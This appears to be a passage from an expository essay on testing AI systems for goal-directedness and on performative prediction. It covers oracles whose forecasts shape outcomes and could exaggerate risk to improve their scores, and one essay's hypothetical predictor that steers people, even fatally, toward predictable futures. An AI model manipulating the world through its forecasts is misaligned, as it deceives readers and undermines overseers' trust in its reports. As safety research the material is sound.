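This flexibility costs little when the agent doesn't use it. The probability of never switching in T steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which comes to 1/(T + 1). Over 50 steps that adds at most about 3.9 to the agent's score. An actual switch costs more. Changing goals at step 20 adds about 4.4, or as much as three steps of pure guessing, so an agent that kept switching would soon lose its advantage. (The switching prior doesn't combine well with the integral over error rates, so for this path Orseau and colleagues averaged over 50 fixed rates instead.)

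With the switching prior, the agent score improved from 92.14 to 30.30, and the verdict changed from overwhelmingly "device" to overwhelmingly "agent". The triangle's path was the same both times, and only the range of agents the observer considered had changed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because any such measure reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues accept much of this. They subtitled their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency" and call the posterior a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. But an observer who has fixed the two families in advance can't choose the likelihoods. Even with the switching prior, the test would not have favoured the agent hypothesis if the triangle had been wandering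 at random.

### Which stance do the devices stand for?

Orseau and colleagues present devices as a formal version of Dennett's physical stance and set the design stance aside in a footnote. One sympathetic critic objected that devices capture the design stance instead. The rule "Turn if there is a wall ahead" doesn't mention the triangle's material or the forces on it, so it is closer to how people predict what Dennett's alarm clock will do.

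The objection is right about the experiments, although the match is not exact. If a clock breaks and starts ringing an hour late, the design stance fails, but an observer who fills in a table by counting would soon learn to expect the late ring.

The mislabelling does little harm when we judge an oracle. The main alternative to "it likes calm banks" is a rule such as "it prints the lowest accurate number", which a device hypothesis can express directly without simulating the computer's circuits. But a verdict of "device" then means only that some rule about inputs and outputs predicts better than the goals considered, not that a physical model does.

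Later researchers have mostly replaced the devices instead of relabelling them. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo take the physical side more literally, starting from a system's internal states and the laws by which these change. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) They check whether one can consistently read the states as beliefs and the outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. This can show that an agent description is possible, but unlike the Bayesian test, it doesn't test whether that description predicts better than another.

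*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) keeps the comparison but replaces the device with random choice. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour from a goal than by chance. In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese has an average log probability of −0.50 per choice, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

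Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, make a similar substitution. They ask how much more likely a behaviour would be if it were produced by optimising a random reward function than if it were picked at random. They estimate this by generating examples of both kinds, training a classifier to tell them apart, and converting its confidence into odds, without calculating the two probabilities themselves. This makes the idea easier to apply to larger systems, but they concede that the 2018 device mixture seems more elegant.

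Xu and Rivera's results are mixed. In small artificial decision problems, the classifier's best clue was whether the behaviour ever got stuck in one state, which fits the idea that agents keep their options open. They call their tests in a simulated taxi game inconclusive. In language models, a classifier could distinguish models trained on a few words of each text from models trained on all of them, and this carried over to a second set of texts. This is evidence that training leaves a detectable trace inside a model, but it is evidence about goals only if training on fewer words makes a model more goal-directed, which Xu and Rivera assume by analogy with rewards that come rarely.

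Both substitutions make goals look better than they should. At the ten forks, "it wants the balloon" beats coin-tossing by 93 to 1, but it beats a two-row table by only about 3 to 1. Random choice is a weak alternative, and a test of whether a simple rule would do as well has to include the simple rule.

### Mistakes that are not slips

The same critic objected to how the method models imperfect agents. In the experiments, an agent knows the whole maze and always knows the best move, but sometimes slips and makes a wrong move, with all wrong moves equally likely. But a weak chess player who loses to a grandmaster was trying to win throughout, and made many of their bad moves because those moves looked good to them, not because they randomly slipped from perfect play.

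False beliefs cause more trouble for the test than clumsiness does. Suppose that at each of the ten forks the system goes to where the balloon was last time, and that the balloon has since moved on five occasions, so the system reaches it five times out of ten. The formula gives this a probability of 1/2772, which is lower than the probability under coin-tossing, so the result counts as evidence against the goal. If the observer assumes instead that the system wants the balloon and expects it to stay put, every choice was the best one given that belief, and the probability is 1/11, which is 252 times as high.

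The general theory in the 2018 paper allows an agent to start with an imperfect model of its environment and learn from experience. The experiments didn't use this feature, and an observer who used it would have to decide which mistaken models to consider.

MacDermott and colleagues offer a better model of mistakes. For every level of success an agent might achieve, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. Under this model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. In a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, their measure fell towards zero as they made the behaviour more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But the model still assumes that the agent knows the likely results of its actions. Like the 2018 formula, it can also give the same score to a system that reliably does the best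 possible thing and one that reliably does the worst, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the latter a negative score.

Even recent tests of AI systems compare their behaviour with perfect play. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts a language model in 300 grid worlds, with ten runs in each, and compares its moves with those of a shortest-path algorithm. The model receives each grid as text. If it misread the text, it could head in the wrong direction, and its moves alone would look much like those of a model with no goal. The study also examines the model's internal representations, which might help distinguish a misreading from the lack of a goal.

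Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, attribute imperfect behaviour to limited planning. Their agents look ahead a limited number of steps, carry out the most promising partial plan, and then plan again. In one maze, an agent uses its only key to get closer to a blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. Their method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner with that goal would take the same route.

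The method's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people who watched ten such paths, against 0.51 for a standard method in which agents know the best plan and act on it noisily. The sample is small, but one example shows why the standard method did badly. When the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, the people changed their minds about which gem it wanted. The standard method's inference stayed largely the same, because noise could account for the retreat. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) goes further, with separate models of mistaken goals, mistaken plans, and mistaken actions such as dropping a block by accident.

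The most direct way to handle false beliefs is to infer beliefs and goals together. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does this for agents that look for objects. Each hypothesis combines a goal with probabilities for where each object might be, and the method estimates how likely the agent's actions would be given both. As the agent sees more, the method updates the beliefs it attributes to the agent. At the forks, this would let an observer consider "it wants the balloon and thinks the balloon hasn't moved" alongside "it doesn't want the balloon".

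None of these methods includes a rival device. They assume the agent has a goal and infer which one. An observer could add their models of imperfect agents to the agent mixture, but would then have to allow equally flexible devices. At the forks, a table with one row for each previous position of the balloon predicts the outdated choices about as well as the false belief does. The table's probability is again roughly 1/36, compared with 1/11 for the agent.

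Allowing false beliefs also makes the agent hypothesis much harder to refute. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe an agent by the environment it believes it is in and the event it is trying to bring about. They prove that any behaviour without randomness is the single best behaviour for some combination of beliefs and goal, because one can always say that the system believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. They point out that this is a challenge for the Bayesian test, and that their theory can't yet be used to distinguish a useful attribution from an empty one. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can remember and work out.

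Prior weights could help by making strange beliefs improbable from the start. This is easiest when the observer already knows a lot about the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts animals with language models. People can safely assume that an animal wants to eat and avoid danger, so its actions reveal what it believes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are often in doubt, and many combinations of the two fit the same actions. Training rewarded good predictions, so making them is the obvious goal to assume, but the paper warns that this goal is very abstract and may not work like a desire.

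## By what process could an oracle settle on one fixed point?

A developer who rewards accurate forecasts might get an oracle that prints whatever forecast will score best once readers have reacted, which looks like pursuing a goal. Or the developer might get an oracle that keeps adjusting its forecast towards what actually happens, without ever using readers' reactions to raise its score. This looks more like what a thermostat does. The two processes lead to different forecasts on the bank-run curve.

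### Maximising the score

Suppose the oracle knows how readers will react and prints the forecast with the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast's expected score is what an honest forecast of the real probability would have earned, minus twice the squared gap between the forecast and the real probability. The honest score is higher when the event is more predictable.

| Forecast | Real probability of a run | Honest score | Penalty | Expected score |
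|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 0.95 | 0.928 | 0.866 | 0.001 | 0.865 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

A forecast of 1 scores best, so the newspaper would report that a bank run was certain when the real chance was 94.6%. Compared with the accurate forecast of 0.9, the oracle loses 0.006 for the error but gains 0.078 because the run has become easier to predict.

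An oracle can also raise its score by understating the risk of disaster, but it gains less than by overstating it. Lowering the forecast from 0.1 to 0.03 reduces the real probability by less than two percentage points, while raising the forecast from 0.9 to 1 adds almost five. A score-maximising oracle would predict disaster only because readers respond more strongly to exaggeration at the high end of this curve.

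Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is about 0.97, which makes the real probability about 0.94. The oracle does not forecast 1 because its score would be minus infinity if that forecast turned out wrong.

### Why the best report is rarely accurate

The penalty for a small exaggeration is almost zero. If the oracle prints 0.91 instead of 0.9, the real probability rises to about 0.906. The error is less than half a percentage point, and the penalty, which squares the error, is about 0.00003. The gain in predictability is about 0.01, over 300 times the penalty. An accurate forecast therefore can't be the best one here, since a slightly more extreme forecast always scores better.

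Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it is normal for an inaccurate forecast to score higher than a fixed point. Their first result is that no strictly proper scoring rule prevents this. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction curve that has only that fixed point and on which some inaccurate forecast scores higher. This happens even though moving the forecast away from the fixed point moves the actual probability by a smaller amount.

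On Chan's drift curve, the real probability moves a fraction of the way (the pull) from the baseline to the forecast. If the baseline is 0.3 and the pull is one quarter, the only accurate forecast is 0.3, which scores 0.58 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 0.2 scores higher, at 0.59, even though it makes the real probability 0.275. With the same baseline and a pull of one half, the highest-scoring forecast is 0, although the event then happens 15% of the time.

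The second result is that if someone draws a reaction curve at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report. Under the quadratic rule, an exception can occur only if the fixed point is exactly 0.5, where a small change in probability doesn't affect predictability, or if the curve is exactly flat at the fixed point, so that small changes in the forecast have no influence.

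Under the quadratic rule, the best report's error is at most the curve's steepest slope times the report's distance from 0.5. The slope is how far the real probability moves for each point the forecast moves. In the drift example with a pull of one quarter, the limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the actual error. In simulations with straight-line curves and two outcomes, the worst error reached the theoretical limit for every slope up to one half, where it was 25 percentage points. The corresponding limit for the logarithmic rule is less than half as large.

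Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated straight-line reactions and the quadratic rule. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the real probabilities, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this toy setting. Surprisingly, the error depended more on how far the fixed point was from an even split between the outcomes than on how strongly the forecast influenced them. Real reaction curves may differ greatly from random straight lines, so these figures are only a rough guide.

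A developer could try to discourage exaggeration with a different scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, some rules keep the best report as close to accurate as the developer likes, if the developer knows a limit on the curve's slope. But the stakes under these rules grow exponentially with the forecast. A mistake near two thirds could lower the oracle's score vastly more than the same mistake near one half, so the oracle might learn to forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar problem, and that no rule can provide the guarantee for three or more outcomes.

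Even a rule that makes the oracle almost perfectly accurate can favour one fixed point. If the stakes grow with the forecast probability of a run, the oracle will print about 0.9, and if they grow with the probability of no run, it will print about 0.1. A developer who only wanted accuracy would therefore make a run likely or unlikely by choosing between these two versions of the rule.

### A tie between calm and panic

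Suppose instead that the oracle considers only accurate forecasts and prints the one with the highest score. It would avoid 0.6 but have no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, like the oracle described earlier that prefers predictable worlds. These two forecasts also tie under the logarithmic rule, where each scores −0.325, because both rules treat "run" and "no run" symmetrically.

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, an accurate forecast that lies between two others scores lower than at least one of them, so the rule excludes the middle forecast. If the rule is also symmetric, the highest-scoring accurate forecast is the one furthest from 0.5. Researchers describe this as a pull towards low entropy, where entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has the highest entropy of any yes-or-no event, and a certain outcome has none.

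Something else would have to break the tie between calm and panic, such as a rounding error or the order in which the oracle considers its options.

### Correcting the forecast

An oracle could also reach a fixed point by repeatedly correcting its forecast. It prints a probability, learns the actual probability that resulted from that forecast, and prints that next time. It could learn the actual probability from many similar banks, or work it out internally before printing anything. Treutlein and Hudson, who also worked on the score maximisation results, analyse this process in detail.

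Suppose a run has a baseline probability of 0.2 and the oracle starts by forecasting that number. Printing 0.2 makes the real probability 0.158. Printing 0.158 makes it 0.129, and the next corrections give 0.113, 0.106 and 0.102, approaching 0.1. If the baseline is 0.7, the forecasts rise through 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, reaching 0.891 after twelve corrections and approaching 0.9.

The slope of the curve at each fixed point explains this. At a fixed point, one of the three brackets in the formula for the curve is zero, so the slope is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of the other two:

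- at 0.1, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4
- at 0.6, it is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225
- at 0.9, it is 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64

Each correction leaves about 40% of the forecast's distance from 0.1 when the forecast is near 0.1, and about 64% of its distance from 0.9 when it is near 0.9. Near 0.6, the distance from 0.6 grows by about 22.5% with each correction, so the forecast moves away unless it started at exactly 0.6. No correction on this curve carries the forecast across 0.6, so an oracle that starts from the baseline settles at 0.1 if the baseline is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above.

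The literature calls every fixed point, including 0.6, "performatively stable". This means that an oracle has no reason to change its forecast after printing 0.6 and seeing the result, but nearby forecasts need not move towards 0.6.

Correction can also go on forever. In the earlier example of a government that rescues a bank whenever the forecast probability of failure is at least 0.5, an oracle that corrects its forecast would alternate between 0.1 and 0.8, since printing either one makes the other true. A score-maximising oracle would print 0.5, because under the quadratic rule that forecast earns 0.5 whatever happens and every other forecast earns less on average. The government would then rescue the bank, and the real probability of failure would be 0.1.

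Treutlein and Hudson compare correction to a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the oracle's beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs in response to the forecast. At least one part can improve its choice unless the forecast is a fixed point. But if the forecasting part moves first and anticipates how the beliefs will change, the same game produces the score-maximising report.

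### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that would most improve the score. Whether the oracle learns to exaggerate depends on what the calculation of that direction includes. Under the quadratic rule, the rate at which the expected score changes as the forecast rises is

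4 (f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction curve. The first term measures the benefit of moving the forecast closer to the real probability. The second measures the benefit of changing the real probability itself. At the accurate forecast of 0.9, the first term is zero and the second is 1.6 × 0.64, or about 1.02, so the score improves if the forecast rises.

A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant in this calculation. If the developer applies one to the real probability, the second term disappears. The forecast then changes only when it is inaccurate, and always toward the real probability.

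Ordinary training on outcomes does this without special instruction. Suppose the oracle prints 0.7, which makes the real probability 0.718. Each run pushes the forecast up and each month without a run pushes it down, and the calculation treats each outcome as given. The average push is slightly upward, in proportion to the gap of 0.018. With small enough steps, training leads to the same fixed points as repeated correction. But individual pushes are much larger than the average, so if the oracle starts close to 0.6, chance may decide which way it goes.

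Training the oracle on records from before anyone published its forecasts gives it even less reason to learn to use its influence, because its forecasts could not have changed those outcomes. But Treutlein and Hudson warn that a model trained this way may still pursue a different objective in new situations.

Other training methods include the missing term. Policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method, try various forecasts and make the high-scoring ones more likely, so they account for every way a forecast affects its own score. The same is true of a system that is trained to estimate the score of each possible forecast and then outputs the one with the highest estimate.

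The forecast's influence can also affect which oracle is chosen without the developer noticing. Suppose a developer tries many training procedures, each of which ignores that influence, and keeps the one whose oracle scores best. If one procedure happens to produce an oracle that prints 1, that oracle will score 0.892 while the accurate ones score 0.82, so the developer will unintentionally select for exaggeration.

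The table shows where each process leads if the oracle starts from the baseline.

| Process | Baseline 0.2 | Baseline 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected score, quadratic rule | 1 | 1 |
| Highest expected score, logarithmic rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Highest expected score among accurate forecasts | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Small steps that raise the expected score, quadratic rule | 0.03 | 1 |
| Repeated correction | 0.1 | 0.9 |
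| Training that holds the outcome fixed | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The fourth row shows that an oracle whose training counts its influence doesn't always find the best report. Climbing in small steps from 0.2, it stops at the lower peak near 0.03, because every nearby forecast is worse. Starting points below about 0.52 lead to that peak, and those above lead to the peak at 1. If the baseline is 0.55, climbing leads to 1, while repeated correction leads to 0.1.

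None of these processes leads to 0.6. Score maximisation rules it out because the outcome would be hard to predict, and correction moves the prediction away from it because the slope there is above 1. An oracle might never print 0.6 because it prefers predictable worlds or because it only corrects its mistakes, so this behaviour alone doesn't show which.

Treutlein and Hudson also consider no-regret learning, which judges a forecaster by its regret, meaning how much better a rival would have scored if it knew the real probabilities that the forecasts produced but couldn't change them. An oracle that always prints 0.9 has no regret, because the rival would have printed the same. An oracle that always prints 1 has an average regret of about 0.006 per forecast, because the rival would have printed 0.946, even though this oracle scores higher than the one that prints 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson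 prove that average regret goes to zero in the long run exactly when average error does. Having no regret doesn't select a fixed point, since a forecaster with no regret could switch between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 forever.

Prediction markets reach a similar result by spreading influence over the forecast among many traders. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. A trader with little capital can barely move the average, and so does best by forecasting accurately. With 100 equal traders, a market that settles near the upper fixed point of the bank-run curve would publish about 0.907. A market with a single trader would be the same as the score-maximising oracle and publish 1.

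### Would a predictor choose the easiest future to predict?

The online essay *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that training a system purely to predict could make it behave like an agent. It describes a system that watches an AI lab through a camera and gives probabilities for what the camera will show next. Training reduces the gap between its predictions and the later footage, with less weight on the distant future. The lab's researchers consult the system about whom to hire and which projects to pursue, so its predictions affect what the camera will show.

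According to the essay, a powerful enough system would learn that its own predictions are part of the environment. To be accurate, it would have to find a prediction that comes true once the researchers have read it. A complicated environment would probably allow many such predictions, and the system would output whichever one gave it the best score.

In the essay's example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, each suspect the other of plotting. Bob asks the system what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, and according to the essay, the system would probably choose whichever future was simpler to predict.

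The essay also described a more extreme case, in which a vastly superhuman predictor might find a speech that makes everyone who hears it repeat it and then kill themselves, which would make their behaviour very easy to predict. Such a speech may not exist, but according to the essay, a search through so many self-fulfilling predictions could produce extreme outcomes. The essay also warned about AI systems that combine a predictor with a separate planner that pursues some objective. The predictor might steer the whole system towards predictable futures that are worse for that objective.

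The author later concluded that the argument was wrong and added an explanation at the top. Suppose the system generates futures at random, and currently generates a quarrel 70% of the time and a reconciliation 30% of the time. Each prediction comes true, so 70% of the actual futures are quarrels. Training then compares the system's predictions with a record that already matches them, so the mixture stays at 70/30.

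This is true even if reconciliations are much easier to predict. The system may have a good model of how reconciliations go and a poor one of quarrels, but training will make its model of quarrels slightly better without making quarrels rarer. At most the proportions will drift, and the author thought they would probably drift towards whichever future was already more common.

On the corrected account, the system's learning bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, determines which fixed point it settles on. The author expected simpler fixed points to get more weight. The results might still look strange, but they wouldn't come from a search for the future with the best score.

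The mathematics of the bank run shows why the two arguments reach different conclusions. If every prediction comes true, the reaction curve for the share of quarrels is the line f(p) = p. Every share is accurate and the slope is 1 everywhere, so correcting errors would not change the prediction. But a score-maximising system would move to 0% or 100%, because a lab where people always or never quarrel is easier to predict than one where they quarrel 70% of the time. The original argument therefore works for a system trained by policy gradients, but not for one whose training treats outcomes as given.

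On the bank-run curve, by contrast, a learning bias could determine where the oracle starts, but the slopes would still move it to 0.1 or 0.9.

### Does the oracle have to know about itself?

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a prediction machine whose makers argue about whether it will manipulate the world. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true once announced, so the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician replies that a learning algorithm might cycle between predictions without ever settling on one. Demski later said he was very uncertain who was right.

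In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell argued that such a machine wouldn't search for self-fulfilling predictions by default. Machine learning systems look for patterns in data and treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but it wouldn't recognise that device as itself. Maxwell called this kind of system a dualist.

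Maxwell compared it with a stock analyst who is about to publish a column saying that a company is overvalued. She realises that investors will read it and sell, after which the company will no longer be overvalued, so she scraps the column and looks for one that will still be true after publication. He argued that this check is an extra step, which a system that only turns data into predictions doesn't perform. To perform the check, the system would need to have its answer before it had finished computing it.

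Demski agreed that it matters whether a system deliberately looks for fixed points, but thought the distinction is blurred in practice. He imagined someone who often asks the machine to predict what they will do and then tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still. The machine and the person reach a fixed point together, although neither is searching for one. If the machine can foresee some of this process, it may predict the result straight away.

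Maxwell largely accepted this in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. He described three ways a machine could reach a fixed point without recognising itself, all of which resemble repeated correction.

The simplest process is repeated use. The bank's managers ask for a forecast, react to it, and ask again, and each new forecast takes account of how people responded to the last. Because the answer keeps changing, they may keep asking until it settles at a fixed point. Two machines that have no information about themselves could reach a fixed point in the same way if each received the other's predictions.

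The machine might also model some predictor, which could be a different machine, as always right. While drafting its account of the future, it calculates that this predictor's forecast would change events and make the forecast false. It revises the forecast to match, works out what would happen then, and revises again. Maxwell admitted in the comments that this wouldn't necessarily work, since fixing one part of the account can make another part inconsistent. He still expected a good search to end at a fixed point, because consistent accounts are among the most plausible. Such a search might even find 0.6 on the bank-run curve, if it tested many candidate forecasts and discarded those that failed.

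The third way is through self-simulation. A machine that simulates itself in detail must also simulate its own simulation, and so on, until some copy deep inside runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy directly above the crashed one works out what would happen if there were no forecast, and each higher copy works out what would happen after the forecast made by the copy below it. On the bank-run curve with a baseline of 0.2, the successive answers would be 0.2, 0.158, 0.129 and 0.113. This is one reason an oracle might start from the baseline and then correct itself.

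Maxwell suggested asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its predictions. This is one of the designs that set the selection rule in advance.

A commenter on his first post described a machine that can predict either of two outcomes, ignores its own influence, and learns only from how often each outcome occurs. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. This is the 70/30 mixture, except that about 1% of the A predictions lead to B each round, so the share of A predictions gradually falls to zero. The more reliable of two self-fulfilling predictions can therefore take over without anything maximising a score, though a future gains no such advantage from being easier to predict in detail.

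Another commenter imagined that the machine has a crude picture of itself as a box that always makes the self-fulfilling prediction that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive. The machine works out that such a box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust digital records use more paper. It therefore gives that answer, which is correct.

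The same thing could happen with the bank. If the oracle believes it is a machine that always keeps depositors calm, it will expect a forecast of 0.1, print 0.1 and be right. If it believes it is a machine that spreads panic, it will print 0.9 and also be right. Either way, the result confirms the belief, so further training on outcomes would not push the oracle to revise it. An observer who credited the first oracle with a preference for calm banks would predict its output perfectly, although that preference would come only from the oracle's own belief that it had one.

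## What would the test say about an oracle? A worked example

Suppose an observer has two accounts of how an oracle chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts. In the first, the oracle prefers outcomes that are easy to predict. Heitzig gives this "taste for worlds that are easier to predict" as an example of a hidden goal a predictor might acquire. In the second, the oracle starts from the baseline and corrects its forecast until it is accurate.

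The data in this example are invented. As Xu and Rivera point out, the Bayesian agent-versus-device test has been tried by its inventors only in small grid worlds, so applying it to an oracle is an extrapolation.

A newspaper asks its oracle twelve yes-or-no questions. Each has three accurate forecasts. Repeated correction moves towards the lowest and highest, and away from the middle one, as it does from 0.6 on the bank-run curve. The oracle always prints one of the two attracting forecasts. For a question about a rail strike, the three accurate forecasts are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.7. The outcome is more predictable at 0.05 than at 0.7, because 0.05 is further from 0.5.

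The agent hypothesis is that the oracle prefers the more predictable answer. The device hypothesis is that it goes to the answer on the baseline's side. The baseline for the strike is 0.55, so the agent hypothesis predicts 0.05 and the device hypothesis predicts 0.7. The oracle prints 0.7, as the device hypothesis predicts. A baseline of 0.3 would not have distinguished the two hypotheses, because both would have predicted 0.05.

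That is the only time it prints the less predictable answer.

| More predictable answer | Answer on the baseline's side | Questions | Times the oracle printed the more predictable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | 3 | 3 |
| Higher | Lower | 3 | 3 |
| Lower | Lower | 2 | 2 |
| Lower | Higher | 4 | 3 |

The two hypotheses predict the same answer to five questions and different answers to the other seven. The agent hypothesis matches eleven of the twelve answers. The device hypothesis matches six, which are the five shared predictions and the answer about the rail strike.

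### Seventy-seven to one

Both hypotheses allow for slips at an unknown rate. By the formula of Orseau and colleagues for choices between two options, a hypothesis that matches k answers out of 12 gives the whole record a probability of 1/13 divided by the number of ways to pick k questions out of 12. There are 12 ways to pick eleven questions and 924 ways to pick six, so

- agent: 1/(13 × 12) = 1/156
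- device: 1/(13 × 924) = 1/12,012

If the observer starts with even odds, the odds are now 12,012/156, or 77 to 1 for the agent.

One can also think of this as a forecasting contest. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, note that the logarithm of such a ratio is the difference between the hypotheses' total logarithmic scores, as if each had been used to forecast the data one item at a time. Someone using the agent hypothesis first gives the more predictable answer a probability of 1/2, then 2/3 after one match, 3/4 after two, and so on. If the rail strike comes last, the eleven matches have a combined probability of 1/12 and the exception has a probability of 1/13, so the product is 1/156. The order of the questions doesn't change this result.

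Kass and Raftery suggest a rough verbal scale for these ratios. They call anything from 1 to 3 "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 positive evidence, 20 to 150 strong, and anything higher very strong. On this scale, 77 is strong evidence.

However, the agent hypothesis leads partly because the device hypothesis predicts the record poorly. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce this exact record with a probability of 1/4096, about three times the probability under the device hypothesis. The agent hypothesis's lead over coin-tossing is only 26 to 1.

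The observer may also have reason to start with uneven odds. Someone who knows that training held outcomes fixed might think beforehand that correction from the baseline was ten times as likely as a preference for predictability. After the same answers, the odds in favor of the agent would then be only 7.7 to 1.

### Trying several goals

So far the observer has considered only one goal. Suppose the observer now considers four: predictable outcomes, calm readers, high share prices and more newspaper sales. The observer also considers four rules, such as choosing the answer on the baseline's side or the one nearest to last year's figure. Every goal and rule except the preference for predictable outcomes matches six answers.

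With equal weights, the agent mixture gives the record a probability of

¼ × 1/156 + ¾ × 1/12,012 = 1/600.6.

The device mixture still gives it 1/12,012, because all four rules do equally well. The oracle's answers haven't changed, but the odds fall from 77:1 to 20:1, which is on the border between positive and strong evidence.

The odds fall because the observer had to divide the starting probability among four goals, three of which turned out to be useless. If there are n goals and all but one match six answers, the odds are 1 + 76/n. With 20 goals they are 4.8 to 1, and with 100 they are 1.8 to 1.

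Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes searches for particles of unknown mass, where a chance excess in the data is much more likely to appear somewhere in a wide range of masses than at one particular mass. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, searching the whole range made a chance excess as large as the one observed about 100 times as likely, but the evidence was still strong enough after correcting for this.

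An observer who tries many goals on an oracle faces the same risk. If the oracle chose its answers by coin toss, a goal chosen in advance would match at least eleven answers out of twelve about 0.3% of the time. With four unrelated goals, the chance that at least one matches that well is 1.3%, and with 100 it is 27%.

Grosso and colleagues explain that statisticians who calculate false-alarm rates account for the search at the end, by correcting the result, while Bayesians account for it at the start, by spreading their prior probability. Both must make an adjustment, and its size depends on how many possibilities the data can tell apart. If the preference for calm readers had favoured the same answer as the preference for predictability on all twelve questions, two of the four goals would match eleven answers, and the odds would be 39 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The observer would then have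 good evidence that the oracle had one of these two goals, but no evidence about which.

It is also unclear how finely to divide the goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin. A finer goal can similarly account for the rail strike. "It prefers the more predictable answer, except about rail strikes" matches all twelve answers and gives them a probability of 1/13, which is 924 times their probability under the device description.

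But nobody would have proposed this goal before seeing the answers. An observer allowing for one exception in advance would have had to consider twelve such goals, one for each question. Weighted equally, the twelve goals together give the record a probability of about 1/134, and the odds are 90 to 1, barely better than the 77 to 1 for the simple goal with an unexplained slip.

### What the device can respond to

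The device hypothesis has so far been a single rule about the baseline. In the maze experiments, the observer instead learned each row of the device's table from the triangle's behaviour, and the observer can do the same for the oracle.

Suppose the table has two rows, one for questions whose more predictable answer is the higher number and one for questions where it is the lower number. There are six questions of each kind. In the first row, the oracle printed the higher number six times out of six, which has a probability of 1/7. In the second, it printed the lower number five times out of six, which has a probability of 1/7 × 1/6 = 1/42. The probability of the whole record is

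1/7 × 1/42 = 1/294.

The agent's lead over this device is 294/156, or about 1.9 to 1, which Kass and Raftery would consider barely worth mentioning.

The agent keeps this small lead because its hypothesis treats all twelve questions alike, whereas the table has to learn the two kinds separately.

Other device tables do much worse. Each row below compares the single goal, which has a likelihood of 1/156, to a device whose table distinguishes different features of the question.

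| Features the device's table distinguishes | Rows | Probability of the oracle's answers | Odds for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/10,296 | 66 to 1 |
| Which answer is on the baseline's side | 2 | 1/16,800 | 108 to 1 |
| Which answer is more predictable | 2 | 1/294 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Both of these features | 4 | 1/960 | 6.2 to 1 |
| Every question separately | 12 | 1/4,096 | 26 to 1 |

More features don't always improve the device's score. Adding the baseline's side to the useful feature makes the score worse, because the observer has to learn four rows from the same twelve answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains more generally that a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it may give little to the ones that occur.

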